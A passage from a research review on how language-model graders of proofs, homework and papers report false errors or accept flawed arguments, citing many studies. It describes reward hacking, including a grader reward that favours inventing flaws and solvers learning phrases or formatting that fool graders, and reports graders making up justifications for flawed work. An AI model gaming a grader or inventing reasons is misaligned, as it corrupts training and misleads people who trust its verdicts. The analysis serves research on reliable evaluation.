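Nearly all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, which the models flagged 30 percentage points more often. The share flagged fell by 8 points for solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning (95% interval −20 to +3), so there is no sign that the answer helped there. This second group has only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the labels of 16 of them after the other reviewers failed to.

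A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that those answers were correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answers, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answers. The reasoning in the solutions was the same each time, so the models must have relied heavily on whether the final answer matched the one they were given.

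This may explain why a reference solution helps in some studies and not in others. In the Open Proof Corpus, giving the models a correct solution changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes were statistically significant. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, so a grader still has to follow the argument.

### Marking students' work

Whether a model's marks are too high or too low depends on the course and the marking scheme. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models marked perfect handwritten solutions accurately but consistently gave imperfect ones slightly too many marks. The marks varied most in electromagnetism, where a missing or wrong intermediate step makes it unclear how many marks a solution deserves.

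*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that, in a proof-based university course, graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on the quality of 87% of solutions, while the model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67%. On one late part of a problem, the figures were 93% and 33%. Disagreements between the assistants often arose because one of them had overlooked an error. Those between the model and the assistants often arose because the model penalised a real mistake more heavily or required steps that the course allowed students to skip.

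A marking scheme can remove much of this bias. Without one, all six models tested by Ma and colleagues graded olympiad proofs too generously, by an average of 0.9 points out of 7 for o3 and up to 2.6 for GPT-4o. With a marking scheme and a reference solution, o3's average bias was almost zero because the marks that were too high cancelled out those that were too low. Its individual marks still differed from the experts' by about one point on average.

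Even experienced markers differ over how much working to demand. *PhysElite* (2026), which tests models on olympiad physics problems, averages the scores of three model graders. Two human experts agreed at a rate of 0.95, compared with 0.81–0.87 for pairs of models. In one disagreement over a small model's solution to a thermodynamics problem, a human expert gave full marks because the formula in the solution follows from a standard integral. The model grader also accepted the final answer but judged that this step needed more explanation.

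A model that grades handwritten work may receive only a transcript of it. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which uses homework from a university course on electrical circuits, one model transcribes the pages and another grades the transcript. If the first model misreads a minus sign, the second may accurately report an error in the transcript that the student did not make.

### Refereeing research papers

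Refereeing a paper is harder than marking a solution, because there is no reference solution and most of the paper is probably right. Zubeldia and colleagues inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers on them. The errors included altered equations, inconsistent numbers and misquoted citations.

GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 81% of those in the machine learning papers. For mathematical errors alone, it found 76% in astrophysics and 91% in machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 45% with a 978-line prompt. An ordinary referee report may discuss a paper's importance without going through its equations, so the 2% figure doesn't show that the model was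 unable to find the errors.

Finding a planted error is good evidence that the grader had the right reason, because the researchers know exactly what they changed. The grader's other complaints are harder to judge, because each may be a hallucination or may identify a real mistake in the original paper that nobody had noticed. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which used 100 planted errors, concludes that experts would have to check each complaint by hand.

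*K2-Horizon* (2026) tested how well eleven models could find mathematical defects in preprints, using the corrections authors made in later versions as a guide to the real defects. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, and the other models reported between 2 and 7. Because authors do not correct everything, the scoring did not penalise extra reports, which favours models that report more. The scores therefore measure how many of the known defects each model found, but not how many of GPT-6 Astra's reports were correct.

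## When does a model grader report errors that are not there?

Model graders report more false errors when something pushes them to list problems or they have trouble reading the work. On published research papers, the share of error reports that matched a real error ranged from 6% for OpenAI's o3 to 83% for a checker built on GPT-5, though much of that gap may come from differences in how researchers counted matches.

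### Three kinds of false complaint

Here is a correct proof that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every positive odd number n:

> Write n = 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). One of k and k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

A grader could wrongly object to it in at least three ways:

- "The proof fails for k = 0, because 0 is not a multiple of 8." The grader has invented this flaw outright, since 0 = 8 × 0.
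- "The proof assumes that k is even." The grader has misread the proof, which only needs k or k + 1 to be even.
- "The proof is invalid because it does not show that one of k and k + 1 is even." The proof does leave this out, but anyone who can follow the rest knows that even and odd numbers alternate. The complaint is over-strict.

The complaints about k = 0 and about k being even are invented errors, because the proof contains neither flaw. The over-strict complaint is not invented, because the step really is missing. Studies often count all three complaints together, although each needs a different check. A reader can catch a misreading by comparing the complaint with the text, but needs some mathematics to refute an invented flaw. Whether a complaint is over-strict depends on the standard the work has to meet. In VerifierBench, almost all of GPT-5.5's wrong rejections were over-strict.

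### A reward for the right score

Training can teach a grader to invent flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found such a loophole while building a DeepSeek model that writes proofs and grades them. Experts gave each training proof a score s, which was 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. The grader had to summarise the issues it found and then give its own score, s′. If its answer followed the required format, it earned

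reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This formula does not depend on whether the issues are real. Suppose an expert gives 0 to the induction proof that never checks n = 1.

| What the grader writes | Its score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The proof never checks n = 1, which is fatal | 0 | 1 |
| A line of algebra is wrong (it is correct) | 0 | 1 |
| The proof never checks n = 1, which is minor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| There are no issues | 1 | 0 |

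The false complaint gets the same reward as the accurate one, and twice the reward of a report that finds the real gap but judges it too leniently.

Shao and colleagues describe the loophole only for flawed proofs. On a correct proof, a score of 0 earns nothing, so the reward discourages inventing a fatal flaw. But a grader is often unsure whether a proof is correct. Suppose that 70% of proofs written in a clumsy style have a fatal flaw, the other 30% are correct, and the grader can't tell them apart. A score of 0 then earns 0.7 on average, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 1 earns 0.3. The grader does best by giving them all a 0 and naming a flaw in each, which means inventing one for the 30% that are correct.

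The grader was still somewhat useful despite the loophole. A second model, trained to judge the grader's reports, rated their quality at 0.85 out of 1 on average. That could mean that 15% of the reports were worthless or that 30% were half right, with the rest fully correct. Shao and colleagues then also made the reward depend on the second model's rating.

### Does asking for faults produce them?

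An instruction to find errors might have a similar effect, because a list of invented problems also looks like a good response. The most direct evidence comes from Naik and colleagues, whose strict grading prompt made GPT-5.2 reject many more correct proofs. But the extra rejections may have come from over-strict complaints rather than invented flaws.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured separately whether critiques of code found real bugs and whether they invented false ones. The paper describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether the critique caught the inserted bug, whether it contained a "nitpick", and whether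 it contained a "fake problem".

In one example, the task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that this check would also accept files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir2". It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading. The task did not require writing, so this was at most a nitpick.

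CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, but model critiques also contained far more nitpicks and fake problems than human ones. Models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by forcing the model to begin further comments. They generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

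predicted quality + λ × number of comments

A larger λ favoured longer critiques, which caught more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims.

Forcing a comment resembles asking for another fault, so this is indirect evidence that such requests produce false reports. Part of the effect comes from the number of comments. If each comment has some chance of being right and some chance of being wrong, a longer list will contain more of both. An instruction to find faults would do further harm if it also made each comment less reliable. Testing this would require giving a grader the same correct work with a neutral prompt and with a fault-finding prompt, then comparing the errors it invents.

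Better training can help a model grader catch more real errors and report fewer false ones. CriticGPT without forced comments caught more real problems than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and made fewer spurious claims. Human contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some, and their edited critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's own while catching about as many bugs.

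McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, human reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The critiques were therefore useful, even though about three-quarters of them did not substantially change the rating.

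### Searching published papers for errors

When a model searches a paper for mistakes, precision is the share of its reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it reports.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged each error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 of every 16 of its reports matched no known error.

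About 15 of every 16 errors that o3 reported were counted as false, but some may have been correct, because the scoring treated the list of known errors as complete. The precision and recall imply that o3 made about 315 reports, or nearly four per paper, while the average paper had only 1.1 listed errors. With that many reports, its precision would have been only 29% even if it had found all 91 listed errors.

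Son and colleagues defend their scoring with case studies in which experts checked the reports of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on withdrawn papers. The experts found only one real error that was not on the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Several other reports were clearly hallucinations:

- o3 claimed that a mathematics paper misquoted a standard result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism. The paper's formula was correct, but it may look different from the versions common online. The paper's real gap was in another section, which neither model criticised.
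- o3 reported a contradiction in a materials science paper between acid concentrations of 0.006–0.016 M and 0.2 M. The lower figures were for the final mixture, and the higher one was for the acid before mixing.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro reported another contradiction in the same paper after attributing measurements of one material to a different one.

The error about the isomorphism is an invented flaw, and the other two are misreadings.

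Later work suggests that unlisted errors are common. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 machine learning papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then to recheck each report to remove false alarms. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers checked all 316 reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The other 53 were false, nearly one per paper. If published papers usually contain several small mistakes, some of the reports that SPOT counted as false were probably right.

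The 83.2% precision may be somewhat too high for papers in general, because the researchers drew the 60 papers from those in which GPT-5 had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, and they judged the reports themselves. GPT-5 also overstated the seriousness of some real mistakes. It labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious, but the researchers agreed on only 62 of these. It caught only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in other papers.

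Newer tools find more errors, but their tests provide less information about false reports. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested a system that divides a paper into parts, checks each one in depth and combines the results. It found 26 of 29 errors in the mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, compared with 16 for a single pass of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures measure only recall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the best single system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, and that all the systems together found 93. Combining the systems' reports would also combine their invented errors, which the study did not count.

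An earlier version of Google's tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Only 55.8% of STOC authors and 64.8% of ICML authors who answered a survey described the feedback as mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Among the most frequent problems were that the tool called a correct proof or argument wrong and that it had trouble reading PDF files, which can lead to misreadings.

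### False statements in peer reviews

A review also makes claims about what a paper contains, and a reader can check these against the paper. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, count such a claim as a hallucination if the paper contradicts it or does not support it. They exclude opinions, such as whether the work is novel. Their taxonomy has nine main categories:

- wrong numbers;
- wrong names or other entities;
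- separate facts wrongly joined together;
- false attribution;
- overgeneralisation;
- faulty reasoning;
- exaggeration;
- errors about time;
- statements whose meaning has changed out of context.

Language models split these into narrower types, and experts removed the overlaps, leaving 265 entries in all. Most of the categories describe ways to misread or misquote a paper, so the taxonomy barely covers flaws invented in a correctly quoted argument.

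To build the test, Lin and colleagues took human-written reviews of machine learning papers and had a language model insert false statements. The model chose a type of error that suited the sentence, such as a changed number in a comment on the results. A further check discarded any rewritten sentence that still meant the same as the original. The experiments covered 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

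Four existing fact-checking programs were 51–52% accurate at judging whether a whole review contained a false statement, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 58% on whole reviews and 80% on single sentences. Its main problem on whole reviews was false alarms. Its scores imply that it flagged about 73% of the unaltered reviews, along with 89% of the altered ones. Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers trained for the task, reached 90% on whole reviews and 94% on single sentences.

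Results on real reviews were quite different. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference and found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. The trained Qwen detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 other reviews, so only 7% of its warnings were right. False statements were much rarer in the real reviews than in the artificial test, where half of the reviews contained one. When they are this rare, even a moderate false alarm rate produces far more false warnings than true ones.

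Claude Opus 4.7, with a prompt and no special training, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only about three of the other reviews. This weakens the case for specialised detectors, although 20 examples are too few for a precise comparison. The 1.7% rate comes from reviews that Lin and colleagues treat as human-written, so it is not an estimate of how often AI reviewers hallucinate.

In another check, the researchers examined 200 statements that their detector had flagged in real reviews, and confirmed only 11 as hallucinations. Some of the false alarms were quotations of exaggerated or unsupported claims from the paper under review. For example, a reviewer's summary might accurately repeat a paper's claim that its method beats all its rivals, even though the paper's own results show otherwise. To judge the reviewer fairly, a detector must distinguish between "the method beats all its rivals"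 and "the authors claim that the method beats all its rivals".

### Misreading handwritten work

Graders are more likely to misread work when they receive it as an image. In *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,244 handwritten solutions to school mathematics problems. They began with correct solutions, used GPT-4o to introduce changes, checked the results and had 43 people copy them by hand. A good grader should accept the 340 solutions in which the change was harmless, such as a renamed variable or the omission of an unnecessary step.

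Four of the models also had to locate the errors in typed versions of the same solutions. They succeeded on about 39–45% of the handwritten solutions and 59–66% of the typed ones. Images of printed solutions were only slightly easier for them than handwriting, so reading mathematics from an image was a bigger problem than untidy writing.

About 85% of the solutions contained a real error, so plain accuracy favoured models that reported errors everywhere. GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 78% and a balanced accuracy of 55%, while the larger GPT-4o had an accuracy of only 51% but a balanced accuracy of 65%. These figures imply that GPT-4o-mini reported an error in nearly 80% of the correct solutions, compared with about 15% for GPT-4o. Nath and colleagues found that the smaller models also often gave wrong reasons when they reported errors. All nine models are now old, and current ones probably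 read handwriting much better.

### What false reports cost

The most obvious harm from false error reports is the time experts spend checking them. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, each time it reads a paper, lists ten possible issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Running it ten times produces about 100 issues, of which on average one is the critical error. If the runs are independent, there is a 35% chance that none finds it.

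Authors may tolerate false claims in the feedback because they know their own work and can dismiss a bad complaint fairly quickly. More than 90% of those who answered the Google survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful. One author said the feedback had caught an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months, and that fixing the bug meant changing or adding seven or eight pages.

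False reports do more damage when the reader knows the work less well. An editor may reject a sound paper because a review describes a plausible flaw, and a student may lose marks for a correct solution. If a grader supplies training rewards, there may be nobody to dismiss a false report. A correct proof then earns a low reward, and the model being trained becomes less likely to write similar proofs.

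An author who believes a false complaint can also damage a sound proof. In the proof about n² − 1, the author might respond to the complaint about k = 0 by adding the condition k ≥ 1. The revised proof would no longer cover n = 1, so it would not prove the original statement.

A grader that invents errors can also mislead automated revision. For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 checked each candidate proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed every check. If each check had an independent 1% chance of inventing a flaw in a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 checks 53% of the time. At a 5% chance, that falls to 4%. The system favoured checks that reported issues when choosing feedback for a revision, so it could choose a single false complaint over 63 correct acceptances. In practice, the proofs of fully solved problems passed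 all 64 checks, which suggests that the trained grader rarely invented flaws in them.

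## When does a model grader accept a wrong argument and invent reasons for it?

Model graders are much more likely to accept a wrong argument when it reaches the right answer, or when its flaw is a missing step rather than a false one. Often the grader overlooks the flaw. In other cases it detects something odd but makes up a reason to accept it, such as that the student must have done a calculation mentally.

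### Overlooking a flaw and explaining it away

A problem asks how far Henry rides between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. He first stops after 20 miles, then again 15 miles before the end. One solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop and that Henry therefore rode 25 miles between the stops. It never mentions the 15 miles or subtracts them from 40.

DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap when grading this solution, but wrote that the student had used the 15 miles "internally" and called the omission minor. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had created the gap by deleting a step from a complete solution, so the grader had no grounds for its claim about the student's thinking. This made-up claim makes the verdict an unfounded acceptance and not just a missed error.

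Sun and colleagues labelled 100 examples of graders' written reasoning by hand. In 65 the grader caught the flaw, in 23 it missed the flaw completely, and in 12 it noticed something odd but invented a justification for it. About a third of the failures involved an invented reason. The figure is rough because the sample is small and some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning.

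It can also be hard to tell whether the grader invented a reason. In another example, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60. The researchers object that the student never wrote this equation. But the student did write that 20, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", which gives some support to the grader's reading.

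### Generous marks for university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model graders pass flawed university-level proofs. Five models tried to prove 272 statements from ten fields of mathematics and computer science. Over more than 1,000 hours, 48 experts marked the proofs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

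The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed best with the experts overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

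Some of these disagreements are about small errors. The experts gave 0.75, a failing score, to a nearly correct proof with one isolated error, so a grader that gave the same proof 0.9 counts as passing a flawed proof. The most lenient graders also passed many bad proofs when the researchers asked only for "pass" or "fail".

Llama 4 Maverick's marks in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave marks about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial proofs that merely look rigorous, and penalise complex analysis proofs for omitting steps that experts consider routine. The models wrote many more flawed proofs in combinatorics, which may explain part of the difference, because even a grader that was equally lenient in every field would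 inflate its marks most there.

A problem in graph theory gives an example of an unfounded acceptance at this level. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that do not cross. Its dual has a new point in each region, including the outside region, and a new line crossing each old one. Each old point lies in its own region of the dual only if the original graph is connected. Two separate triangles have six points, but their dual has three points, six lines and only five regions, so two of the old points must share a region.

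One proof never assumed that the graph was connected, and the expert gave it 0.5. A Claude model missed this gap, gave the proof 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound". It also praised the proof for correctly identifying that each line borders exactly two regions. That isn't true of every plane graph, since a single line between two points has the same region on both sides.

The test's design may have encouraged the graders to invent reasons. Each grader first had to give only a score. The researchers then showed it that score and asked for a justification, so the written reasons could not have led to the score. A grader that had given 0.9 had to find something to praise, much as the models in the "snowballing" experiment justified answers they had already written. But the order cannot be the whole explanation. In other runs, the graders could write an analysis before or after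 their decision, and they often identified serious flaws but still gave generous marks.

A grader can also give too much credit without stating anything false. When a model failed to produce a proof, its answer sometimes contained only the problem and an error message. The experts gave these answers 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. Its comments correctly described the answers as containing no argument, and it gave the credit for things like restating the problem and formatting, which did not justify the marks.

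### A right answer can hide wrong steps

A grader can solve a problem itself and compare answers instead of checking each step. To find out how much this matters, Sun and colleagues made 1,001 flawed solutions that all end with the right answer. The problems range from primary-school word problems to competition mathematics. The researchers introduced one of four flaws:

- they removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information it had not been given;
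- they shuffled the steps;
- they deleted an essential step;
- they had a model replace the reasoning with a circular argument.

The graders gave marks from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a 3 as acceptance. OpenAI's o1 accepted 74.8% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 accepted 48.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 21.1%, and Claude Fable 5 accepted 16.6%. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, no model accepted more than 2.6%. But the solutions with wrong answers contained other kinds of errors, such as bad arithmetic, which may be easier to spot than shuffled steps.

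In a second experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

They then used causal patching, recording a model's internal activity as it read the altered answer and inserting that activity while the model read the original solution. The text still contained the right answer, but 52–86% of the verdicts changed. This shows that the model's internal representation of the answer strongly affects its verdict.

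A wrong final number is itself a new error, so the experiment does not show that a right answer keeps a grader from detecting other flaws. A grader that had detected a missing step but classed it as harmless would also change its verdict once the answer was wrong. The physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues avoids this problem because it kept the solutions the same, and graders still flagged far fewer errors when told that the wrong answers were correct.

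Sun and colleagues also checked whether a model's internal activity reflected a flaw even when the model accepted the solution. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads that activity, to distinguish sound from flawed reasoning, using sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

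The researchers conclude that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning. But in all of the probe's training examples, the model had accepted sound reasoning and rejected flawed reasoning. The probe may therefore have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound, in which case it would fail on flawed solutions that the model accepted. A second probe, whose training also included such solutions, still did little better than chance on them, which is stronger evidence that the model had not clearly registered the flaw.

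People are also somewhat worse at grading such solutions than at solving the problems themselves. In a test with 195 American adults and only primary-school problems, participants solved 80.8%, caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions. Claude Fable 5, the best model, caught 83.4% of the flawed solutions and accepted more than 90% of the sound ones, even though its problems included harder ones. GPT-5 caught only about half of the flawed solutions.

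### Missing steps and small errors

All the models Sun and colleagues tested did poorly when an essential step was missing, although most could recognise a circular argument. The four models built specifically for judging answers caught 74–91% of the circular arguments but only 18–49% of the missing steps.

Part of the problem is that graders and researchers may disagree about what a solution can leave out. A teacher might reasonably give full marks to the solution about Henry's bike trip, for example. The human participants were also close to chance on missing steps. The instructions listed "logical leaps" as errors, but none of the six worked examples explained that a missing step loses marks. One example left out its final subtraction, but the explanation for its mark of 0 mentioned only made-up premises.

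*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a clearer standard. A step counts as correct only if it is true and properly supported, and any step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Experts spent over 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems.

Weaker graders failed because they marked nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues examined the output of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, and found that it often accepted claims that the solution had only partly justified.

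One solution showed that two expressions are equal for a single input and then treated them as equal for every input. The same reasoning would show that x² and x are always equal, because they are equal when x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. It also accepted a proof that left out one of the cases it needed to cover. At least the first of these was a missed error rather than an unfounded acceptance, because the model did not invent an argument to fill the gap.

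Graders may also miss an error because it changes very little of an otherwise good solution. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models often miss local errors in nearly correct solutions. It also finds that models are better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and that explicit marking criteria help.

Graders probably detect errors that conflict with something they can work out themselves, such as the final answer. A missing step doesn't conflict with anything, and a capable model can fill it in without detecting the omission. The size of the change can't be the only factor. Adding one to the final answer is about as small as a change can be, but it reversed at least half of the verdicts in the experiment above. Shuffling the steps changes the whole solution, yet many models accepted the result.

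*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same problems. Pandit and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They had three models grade their own solutions, and a model usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

A model may score higher at checking steps than at writing them even if checking is no easier. Suppose a model writes a solution in which 60% of the steps are correct. If it then marks every step correct without reading any, it judges 60% of them correctly, so its checking score equals its solving score. If it catches even one error without marking a correct step wrong, its checking score is higher.

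### Trusting the question

A grader may also accept a wrong argument because it assumes that the question is sound. Models asked to prove false statements often produce "proofs" of them, and a grader that makes the same assumption may not check for the unsupported step.

One of the exercises that Gonzalez and colleagues used is false as written. It concerns orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. A descent is a place where a number is followed by a smaller one, and an alternating ordering goes up and down by turns. The exercise asks for a proof that the number of alternating orderings equals

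(orderings with 0 descents) − (orderings with 1 descent) + (orderings with 2 descents) − …

For n = 2 there are two orderings. The ordering 1, 2 has no descents and 2, 1 has one, so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. But at least one ordering is alternating, whether alternating orderings are defined to start by going up (1, 2) or down (2, 1). The sum is zero for every even n, and for odd n it equals the number of alternating orderings only up to sign.

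The marking scheme warns graders that the exercise is false as stated, and gives full marks only for the corrected statement. A grader that trusted the exercise would instead reward an apparent proof of the false statement and penalise a solver who pointed out the counterexample.

Sun and colleagues tested a related weakness by removing a necessary fact from some questions. Nobody can answer these questions without the missing fact, but the solutions use it as if the question had stated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better than the other models on these questions. This suggests that newer graders are less likely to assume that a question makes sense, though the flaw in this test was missing information rather than a false claim.

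### Seven bad proofs accepted out of 48

Even a strong grader can accept wrong proofs from a much weaker model. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS write 24 proofs for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, set to think at length, accepted seven of them.

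The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 correct verdicts out of 48 is 85.4%. Both figures overstate the grader's usefulness, because every proof it accepted was wrong.

One of the problems asks for which k the sum

C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ

is divisible by n + 1 for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is that k must be even. One of the accepted proofs reaches this answer, but its argument for even k fails.

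The first step of the proof is to show that the sum counts certain tables with n rows. The next is to arrange the rows of each table around a polygon with n + 1 corners, with a star at the remaining corner. Each arrangement can be rotated into n + 1 different positions, so the number of arrangements is divisible by n + 1. The last step is the claim that there are as many arrangements as tables, which would make the sum divisible by n + 1 too.

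This last claim is false. Reading the rows clockwise from the star gives the same table wherever the star is placed. Each table therefore has n + 1 arrangements, and the divisibility comes entirely from the choice of where to put the star. The argument also never uses the assumption that k is even, so it would work equally well for k = 3. But when k = 3 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, which is not divisible by n + 1 = 3.

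GPT-5 wrote in its summary that "the bijection and counting are clear", but the bijection (an exact one-to-one matching) does not exist, so GPT-5 had no basis for accepting it. GPT-5 added that the conclusion matched the known answer, which suggests that the right answer made GPT-5 more likely to accept the proof.

Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts solved the problem. If each verdict had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would accept only about one of the 48 proofs. The grader must have been repeating its mistakes on the same proofs. Pandit and colleagues similarly found that combining up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller OpenAI model barely helped, but letting the model reason for longer before giving one verdict helped considerably.

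### When the grader supplies the reward

If a grader's verdicts serve as training rewards, a solver learns to write whatever the grader accepts. How much of the reward goes to valid work depends on how often the solver succeeds as well as on the grader. If p is the share of valid proofs, and TPR and TNR are the grader's true positive and true negative rates, the share of accepted proofs that are valid is

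p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

In the tests by Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro rejected 62% of the invalid proofs, and its pass rate implies that it accepted about 91% of the valid ones. Because 67.7% of the proofs were valid, about 83% of those it accepted were valid. If only 10% of a solver's proofs were valid and the grader's rates stayed the same, about 21% of the accepted proofs would be valid.

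Accepting wrong arguments does the most harm when the solver cannot yet prove the statement. Many training methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose a solver makes 24 attempts, all wrong, and the grader accepts three of them. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average is 0.125. The three accepted attempts score 0.875 above the average and the rest score 0.125 below it, so training makes arguments like those three more likely. A perfect grader would reject all 24, and the solver would learn nothing from the problem, which is better than learning a false argument.

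Training the grader doesn't necessarily solve this. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding it when its verdicts on proofs matched human ones. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the grader on solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of which had the right answer. Of the solutions it accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% afterwards, a difference small enough to be noise. The share of solutions with right answers that it accepted fell from 67% to 17%.

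A solution with a wrong answer must contain an error, so a grader that had become better at following the mathematics should have accepted a smaller proportion of such solutions. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader had mainly learned to be stricter and to recognise poor style, such as missing justifications.

Superficial features can predict human verdicts surprisingly well. The researchers trained a very simple classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. It matched the human verdict 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It did well partly because models often failed at geometry, and partly because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, separated sections with a row of hyphens. If a grader learned to reward the hyphens, a solver could get a higher score by adding them to a bad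 proof.

In their 2025 paper, Mahdavi and colleagues said they knew of no public work that had trained a model to write proofs using another language model's verdicts as rewards. More direct evidence shows that wording can fool graders. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which Gonzalez and colleagues cite, found that starting a response with a phrase such as "Thought process:" could lead graders to reward wrong answers. A solver rewarded by such a grader could learn to write the phrase instead of solving the problem.

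## Can a hallucinated judgement be detected from the grader's own behaviour?

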